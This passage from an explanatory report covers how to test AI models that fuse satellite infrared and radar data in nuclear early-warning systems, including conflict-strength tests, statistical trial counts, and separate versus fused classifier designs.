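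Engineers should also vary the strength of the conflict. *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) tested a model on gradually degraded images. The model's accuracy declined slowly with images alone, but when contradictory text was added, it switched sharply from following the image to following the text. A warning model might likewise respond to radar when the conflict is obvious and ignore it when the conflict is slightly weaker. Engineers could lower the radar evidence step by step and record the level at which the warning stops. In the log-odds example, this would distinguish the full sum, which stops warning at −2, from the rule that requires more than +3.

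An easier check is to compare the fused model's errors with those of the same model given one input. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) did this for two models that received faces and voices. With voices alone, one model's wrong answers were heavily biased toward "neutral". That bias almost disappeared when the model also received faces, and its errors then resembled those it made with faces alone. The paper concludes that a second input doesn't necessarily act as a correction. Similar errors could also reflect a justified preference for the better input, so this check is more useful for identifying models that may rely too much on one input than for ruling that problem out.

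#### How many pairs are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of mismatched pairs. Its chance of passing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is about 1 percent. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. These figures apply to each kind of mismatch separately, so 300 successful trials in one direction give no bound for the other.

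The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to ensure with simulated data. If engineers make 300 pairs by adding different noise to ten launches, all the versions of one launch may pass or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 pairs amount to only ten trials, and the bound is 26 percent rather than 1 percent.

#### How realistic the pairs are

Even 3,000 independent pairs give a bound only for conflicts like the ones tested. Randomly shuffled pairs may be unrealistic, such as a plume over one continent combined with radar data from a sector that could never see the missile. A model might reject such a pair because it is implausible and still trust infrared in a believable conflict. These pairs could also make a sound model appear to rely too much on infrared, since it should disregard an empty screen from a radar that has no view.

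A better simulation would start with a physical cause, such as sunlight on high clouds, and calculate what each sensor would record at that place and time. Kim's team took a similar approach when it photographed people behind glass. But designers can simulate only the causes they have thought of. Before 1983, they might well have left out the alignment of satellite, clouds and sun that probably caused the Soviet false alarm.

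Operational records could fill some of this gap. According to the 2011 instruction, as quoted by Hayes, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The records should contain a real conflict whenever satellite crews dismissed a false detection in an area that a radar could see clearly, or a radar picked up a false target within a satellite's view. Most of these conflicts would be minor and familiar, but they would include sensor behavior that no simulator reproduces. Developers would need to keep some of them out of training for testing, because a model trained on conflicts from one source could pass a test from the same source by relying on that source's peculiarities.

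A mismatched-pair test can show that contrary radar data change the model's output in the cases tried. But none of these pairs includes a real nuclear attack, so the test can't measure how often the model would be right in a war.

### Designs that keep separate verdicts

Designers could avoid much of this uncertainty by giving each sensor its own classifier. The radar classifier would receive no infrared data from the satellites, so that data could not affect its output. Engineers could confirm this by inspecting the system's wiring and code, without a large statistical test. They could not be as sure about a radar score taken from inside a jointly trained network, because infrared information may have reached it through shared layers.

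The table compares three designs, using the same prior and thresholds as the log-odds example. It assumes that the fused models weight both sensors correctly.

| | Separate classifiers that must agree | Fused score beside separate verdicts | Fused score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared +8, radar −1 | No warning | Warning, with radar shown as unsupportive | Warning |
| Infrared +5, radar +2 | No warning | Warning, with radar shown as weak | Warning |
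| Can radar withhold confirmation? | Yes | Yes, if officers use its verdict | Not separately |
| Can officers see a conflict? | Yes | Yes | Not from the score |
| Effect if the fused part neglects radar | No fused part | Fused score is wrong, but radar's verdict remains | Neglect may go unnoticed |

Requiring the sensors to agree means missing more real launches. If infrared detects 99 percent of launches, radar detects 95 percent, and their misses are independent, both sensors will detect about 94 percent (0.99 × 0.95). This figure would change little if the misses were not independent. It would be 94 percent if the sensors never missed the same launch, and 95 percent if infrared missed only launches that radar also missed. A rule that accepted a detection from either sensor would catch 99.95 percent of launches if the misses were independent.

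A large attack would give a nuclear warning system many chances to confirm a missile, even with a miss rate of 6 percent. If each of five missiles independently had a 94 percent chance of confirmation, the probability that none was confirmed would be less than one in a million. The main danger is a shared cause of failure, such as a radar that is out of service or that an enemy has destroyed. All five missiles would then go unconfirmed, so a strict agreement rule needs a procedure for a sensor that is not working.

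The same trade-off appears in tracking research, in the choice of formula for combining sensors' estimates. *Multiobject fusion with minimum information loss* (2019) compares weighted arithmetic and weighted geometric averages of sensors' estimates of how many objects are present at each location. With equal weights and estimates of 0.9 and 0.01, the arithmetic average is about 0.46 and the geometric average is about 0.09. A near-zero estimate from either sensor pulls the geometric average down sharply, so that rule loses an object that one sensor misses. The arithmetic rule keeps the object but is also more likely to keep a false alarm. The paper concludes that neither rule is better in general.

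The geometric rule works badly where only one sensor has a view, because a low estimate from the other sensor doesn't indicate whether an object is present. Infrared and radar have this problem for much of a missile's flight. Separate classifiers should therefore have at least three possible verdicts: support, contradiction and no view. An early plume would then produce "infrared supports, radar has no view yet", which is a valid early report but not a confirmation.

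Supporters of full fusion can point to a possible gain in accuracy. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automation in nuclear systems, cites arguments that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, partly because it can process so much data quickly. It presents this as a possibility, not a measured result. Fusion has a clear advantage when both signals are weak. With infrared at +5 and radar at +2, the full sum is +1, which triggers a warning, but the agreement rule gives none. Compared with the full sum, the agreement rule in this example can only remove warnings, including some correct ones, because two scores above +3 always outweigh the prior of −6.

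Richter and Tom describe dual phenomenology as giving up some of these advantages for a second, distinct way to identify a missile. The combined design gives up fewer of them. Officers could use its fused score for early alerts and for estimating a missile's path, and its separate verdicts to decide whether to call an attack confirmed. The combined design seems the best of the three for strategic warning, if the rules forbid officers from treating the fused score as a third source or as a replacement for a missing verdict.

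Separate classifiers can still make correlated errors. If developers trained both on the same simulator, a mistaken assumption in it about enemy missiles could cause errors in both. A false infrared alert from a satellite might also prompt radar operators to search one area and accept weaker echoes there, which would make a false radar detection more likely. The designers would have to record whether the radar found the object by itself or only after an alert, and use the same detection threshold in both cases.
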